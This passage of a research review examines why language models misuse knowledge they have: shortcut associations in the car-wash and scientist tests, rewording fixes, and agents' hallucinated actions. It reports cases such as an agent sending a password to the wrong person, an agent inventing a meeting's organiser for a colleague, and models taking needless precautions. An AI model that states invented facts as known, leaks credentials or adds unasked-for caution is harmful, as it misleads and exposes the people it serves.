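The inequality also depends on the assumption that once the prompt has suggested the two candidates, the rest of its content does not change their relative weight. This is a strong assumption, because a good answer depends mostly on weighing the prompt's details. Hu and colleagues argue that it holds when the two cues rarely appear together in the training text. If they often appear together, the model may have learned which one matters and may avoid the error.

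They also derive a looser version, in which the prompt can multiply or divide the weight of each pair by up to a factor B. The shortcut is then sure to win only if it is more than B² times as common. In the invented example, a B of 3 would let the prompt bring the odds back to even.

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how distance and the need for the car combine to affect a model's choice. They compared the probabilities that seven models with downloadable parameters gave to "walk" and "drive" at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for a car wash and for a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if it is close. The car wash requires the car at every distance, but the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both destinations, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97. The car wash lowered the odds of walking by a factor of about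 7 in the least affected model and about 24,000 in the most affected. Even so, six of the seven models preferred walking to the car wash at 100 metres, and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

A roughly constant shift at every distance suggests that the models add the need for the car to the other evidence, which is closer to the looser version than to the strict one. This is only indirect evidence about the assumption, because the coffee-shop prompts did not contain the rival cue.

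The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly chose driving, but its preference for walking was weak even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, so the same shift was enough to change its answer. If the test had included only the car-wash question, the model would have appeared to understand the requirement.

### Choosing the wrong scientist

Hu and colleagues built their first test from the Wikipedia profiles of 9,090 scientists. They selected pairs of very similar scientists. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that fitted both people, followed by one detail that ruled out one of them. This gave 2,925 questions. The models saw the description and the two names, and could not search the web.

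The researchers checked in separate conversations whether the model knew the decisive facts. For the example above, they asked whether Einstein had received the Nobel Prize in Physics, and then whether Witten had.

| Model | Wrong person | Both facts right | Wrong person when both facts right | Share of errors with both facts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.23% | 59.52% | 34.46% | 55.10% |
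| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.56% | 79.28% | 6.04% | 45.31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 23.90% | 76.34% | 18.99% | 60.66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 6.22% | 86.26% | 2.62% | 36.26% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 11.76% | 85.54% | 7.91% | 57.56% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 10.26% | 87.04% | 6.25% | 53.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 2.50% | 97.13% | 2.01% | 78.08% |
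| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 3.15% | 97.74% | 2.59% | 80.43% |

In six of the eight settings, models had both facts right in more than half of their errors. They had both facts wrong in at most 5.5% of errors. Gemini's error rates may be low partly because it wrote the questions.

A model could pass both fact checks by luck, but this probably happened rarely. The correct answer is always "yes" to one check and "no" to the other, so a model that guesses each independently is as likely to get both wrong as both right, even if it favours "yes". DeepSeek without reasoning got both right on 1,741 questions and both wrong on 51. Weak knowledge is harder to rule out, because a model that only leans towards the right answer also passes. Repeating each check would help to detect this.

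When the researchers put both scientists' full profiles in the prompt, the error rate fell to zero in six settings and to 3.38% in the worst. So the models could follow the description, including a word such as "never", and compare two people. They had trouble when they also had to recall the facts.

These results show that ignorance does not fully explain the errors, but they do not show that a misleading association explains the rest. A model that answers with little reasoning has to recall facts about two people and compare them almost at once, and it could fail at this even without an association that favours the wrong name. Claude and DeepSeek improved greatly with reasoning, which fits this simpler explanation as well as it fits Hu and colleagues' own.

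### Everyday choices

The second test used 500 choices like the car-wash question. Hu and colleagues took word associations from a large survey and had GPT write situations in which the obvious association leads to the wrong action. In one, a mechanic is waiting at a ramp to watch a compact tractor's drive belt under load, and the user asks whether to bring the tractor or walk over without it. One model chose walking, even though the mechanic needs the tractor there to check the belt.

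Gemini 3.1 Pro made errors on 3.6% of these questions, GPT-5.2 on 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16.2% and DeepSeek without reasoning on 36.4%. There was no separate check that the models knew the facts, but the situations contain or imply what they needed to know.

Even the lower rates may make the models look better than they are. Every question contains a requirement that rules out the tempting option, so a model that always takes the more cautious option can score well without noticing the requirement. Li and colleagues tested for this habit with 100 pairs of questions, where a small edit to one question in each pair removes the requirement. For example, someone who only wants a gift card from the car wash can walk there. When the requirement was absent, ten models still chose the unnecessary precaution 12% to 39% of the time, compared with 10% for human raters. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed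 a requirement that applied, but it took the precaution in 18% of cases with no such requirement.

### Measured or inferred frequencies

Hu and colleagues inferred the role of frequency from the pattern of errors. They could not measure how often any association occurs in the training text, because the companies that make these models do not publish it. They acknowledge that they cannot show that frequency is the only cause.

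The closest thing to a measurement was a fame score for each scientist, which combined the views, length and external links of the person's Wikipedia page. If models simply tended to choose names that appeared often in their training text, they should have made more errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, but they made fewer in every setting. With low reasoning, Claude's error rate was 17.40% when the wrong candidate was more famous and 34.19% when it was not.

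Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is a link between a person and a particular prize, job or institution, rather than a general preference for famous names. They may be right, but fame may also make the decisive fact easier to recall, since many texts mention Einstein's Nobel Prize. This makes the theory harder to test, because a link between a name and a prize could either mislead the model or help it rule the person out.

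Models with public training text, such as OLMo, would allow a proper test. Researchers could count how often each name appears with each detail in the description, predict the errors from those counts, and check the predictions. Yahia and colleagues did something similar for stereotypes, linking word pairs in the training text to a model's preferences.

### Errors that rewording can fix

A simpler way to look for unused knowledge is to ask the same question in other words. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) sorted the errors of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on trivia and other factual questions. They tried up to 30 rewordings of each question, along with different instructions and randomness settings. If any version produced the correct answer, they called the original error a "semantic illusion". If none did, and the model never expressed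 doubt, they called it a "confabulation". With ten rewordings, 62% of the errors could be fixed this way and 36% could not.

Seven existing methods that use signs of uncertainty corrected about 30% of the fixable errors they detected, but only 2% to 4% of the unfixable ones. Methods that supply outside information corrected about 20% of the unfixable errors.

The result may seem circular, since the researchers defined fixable errors as those that rewording can correct. Kim and colleagues reply that the remedies used only the original question, and that the gap also appeared for methods that involve no rewording. It is still unclear what the label "fixable" means, because the typical fixable question came out right in only 13% to 17% of its rewordings. Some of these models may have been choosing among a few plausible answers and occasionally hitting the right one. Almost any method could easily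 change such an unstable answer. Counting how many correct answers each remedy makes wrong would show how much of its success comes from simply changing answers.

The car-wash error also looks fixable. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 impossible tasks, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon, and padded the tasks with irrelevant numbers. They selected tasks that a model had already failed, so the failure rates do not apply to ordinary requests. In 44% of the tasks, GLM-5.1 identified the problem but still went along with the request. When the researchers asked about the underlying fact in such cases without the surrounding task, models could often supply it.

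A prompt can make a model more likely to use facts it has learned. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 set out the situation and the goal before answering the car-wash question, which raised its success rate from 0% to 85% in 20 trials. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested the same method on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method succeeded in all 100 trials when used alone, but in 0% and 30% of trials when placed inside two longer prompts like those companies use in products.

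Neither experiment included a version where walking was correct, so the prompt may partly have pushed the model towards driving. Li and colleagues found this problem with another prompt. It raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 percentage points on questions with a hidden requirement but did not help the model distinguish them from questions without one.

### Hallucinated actions

An agent can act on something false without stating it. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucinated action as one that rests on invented or misread information and so conflicts with the information available to the agent.

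- Task instructions: an agent calls software functions that its instructions never gave it.
- History: an agent repeats a step that its own record shows it has completed.
- Surroundings: an agent tries to open a chat with Mark, the click fails, and it sends Mark's password to Mike, whose chat is still on the screen.

An action can be wrong without being hallucinated in this sense. An agent that opens the wrong menu in unfamiliar software may have read the screen correctly but lacked experience with the program.

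Agents rarely take the same path twice, which makes such errors hard to reproduce. The researchers therefore ran agents in simulated offices, websites and programming tasks, stopped each one just before a risky decision, and saved everything it could see. They gave each saved record to other models and asked for the next action. OpenAI's o4-mini judged the replies, and its judgments matched human labels on about 76% of a sample of 160.

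| Hallucinated actions | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal is impossible | 45.7% | 59.3% | 41.4% |
| The screen did not change as expected | 20.5% | 38.5% | 46.2% |
| Someone asks what the agent cannot know | 37.1% | 32.3% | 40.7% |
| A pop-up appears | 15.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All situations | 29.0% | 33.9% | 32.4% |

In one case, an agent running on DeepSeek-chat asked a colleague for a meeting's attendee list. The colleague asked which department had organised the meeting, and the agent replied that it was Engineering, although it had no information about this. Zhang and colleagues consider such behaviour rare in people, and suggest that training on open-ended conversation encourages models to fill gaps. Both ideas are conjectures, because they tested neither people nor base models. Their rates come from moments chosen for their difficulty, and from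 models that are now old.

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) covers newer models and does not need a judge. It uses settings in which a program has access to all the facts: small grid worlds, chess positions, and records of software work in a computer terminal. The models answered questions about what they had been shown, what had changed, what caused what, and what they could not determine. The table gives the share of wrong answers for some of these questions.

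| | Grid: visible facts | Grid: cause and effect | Grid: what cannot be known | Terminal: visible facts | Terminal: cause and effect | Terminal: what cannot be known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 25.3% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 25.2% | 3.4% | 9.5% | 10.4% | 39.4% |
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 29.0% | 0.5% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 47.1% |

The first two models used reasoning. GPT-5.5's performance varied by type of question, which a single hallucination rate would hide. It almost never misread visible facts, but it had trouble predicting events in the grid worlds, such as which squares a flood would reach. In the terminal records, it did well on questions about cause, which mostly concerned past events, but it failed almost a quarter of the questions whose correct answer was that the record lacked the information.

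The effect of reasoning also varied. GPT-5.5 got 0.3% of chess questions wrong with reasoning and 48.3% without it. It presumably knew the rules equally well in both cases, so this is another example of a model often failing to use what it knows. But reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.6's rate of errors about cause and effect in the grid worlds from 20.1% to 25.2%.

Most of these tests measured how well models read a record of events, and the terminal records showed work done by GPT-4o mini. Reasoning models often made fewer errors when they answered questions while moving through the grid worlds themselves. Acting can therefore help a model keep track of its surroundings, though errors sometimes increased in long tasks and in tasks that relied on memory.

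### The dispute over the word

Researchers disagree about how many of these failures count as hallucination. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a survey, uses a broad definition. It sorts agents' hallucinations by whether they arise in reasoning, execution, perception, memory or communication, and it counts a plausible plan with a logical flaw as a "reasoning hallucination".

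In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2026), Liu, Gangal and colleagues defend a narrower view, which *HalluWorld* is based on. An output is a hallucination if it makes or implies at least one claim that is false in a stated reference world. The tester must specify that world, what the model can see of it, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Suppose a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address and a model replies that he is fictional and has none. The reply is a hallucination if the passage takes precedence, but correct if the real world does. If an agent understands its surroundings correctly but plans poorly, it has made a planning error rather than hallucinated.

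Under the narrow definition, only one of the two errors Hu and colleagues test for is clearly a hallucination. Choosing Einstein implies that he never won the Nobel Prize, which is false. Recommending a walk to the car wash need not imply anything false, since the car wash is close. Hu and colleagues call both errors hallucination, but Wu and colleagues describe the car-wash failure as a bias in commonsense reasoning.

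The narrow definition treats guessing inconsistently. Liu and colleagues exclude "incentive errors", in which a model may know it is unsure but has learned to sound confident. Yet a guessed birthday is usually a false claim about the world, so their formal definition includes it. That definition applies to a model's outputs, and we can't tell from an output alone what the model believes, which we would need to know to apply the exclusion.

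Kim and colleagues use "hallucination" only for errors stated with confidence, so an answer that openly admits doubt does not count. Only 35% of the papers they reviewed define the term as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 researchers they surveyed, 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

How hallucination is defined affects what a test can measure. If a test checks answers against a reference world, a program can mark them and produce thousands of new questions, but an agent could pass every one and still make terrible plans. A broader test catches more of the failures that matter to users, who lose as much time when an agent plans badly as when it misreads the screen. But it usually needs a human or a model as judge, and its total error count can fall even as one kind of error becomes more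 common.

The right fix depends more on an error's cause than on whether it is called a hallucination. An agent that assumes a click worked needs to check the screen before its next action. One that lacks a fact needs a source, and one that guesses needs a reason to decline to answer. In the car wash example, the model already has the relevant fact, so more documents would not help. It would be better to make the model check what the goal requires. A developer who has only a total hallucination rate can't tell which of these fixes to try. *AgentHallu* (2026) is more useful here because it contains 693 records of agents' work in which people marked the step where the hallucination began and explained its cause.

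### Do people make the same mistake?

People also let a familiar association override something they know. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. Kim and colleagues took the term "semantic illusion" from research on the Moses question.

Some people also get the car-wash question wrong. According to Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, 71.5% of 10,000 people correctly chose driving, a higher success rate than 48 of the models had. Some of the other 28.5% may have clicked without thinking, but the mistake is probably not unique to machines. The closest human comparison would be to give people the scientist questions along with the fact checks, but nobody seems to have done this.

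The resemblance in process is weaker. In Hu and colleagues' theory, the model relies too much on how common something is, which is something like availability bias. But Tversky and Kahneman found that people often ignore how common things are when a description fits a stereotype, an error that a theory based only on frequency would not predict.

The theory does trace the error to human text but, as with McCoy and colleagues' ciphers, not to bad judgement by the people who wrote it. Someone who advises walking when a shop is 50 metres away is giving good advice. Adding examples in which a short distance is not reason enough to walk might reduce the error, since Hu and colleagues expect models to avoid it once they have learned how the two cues interact.
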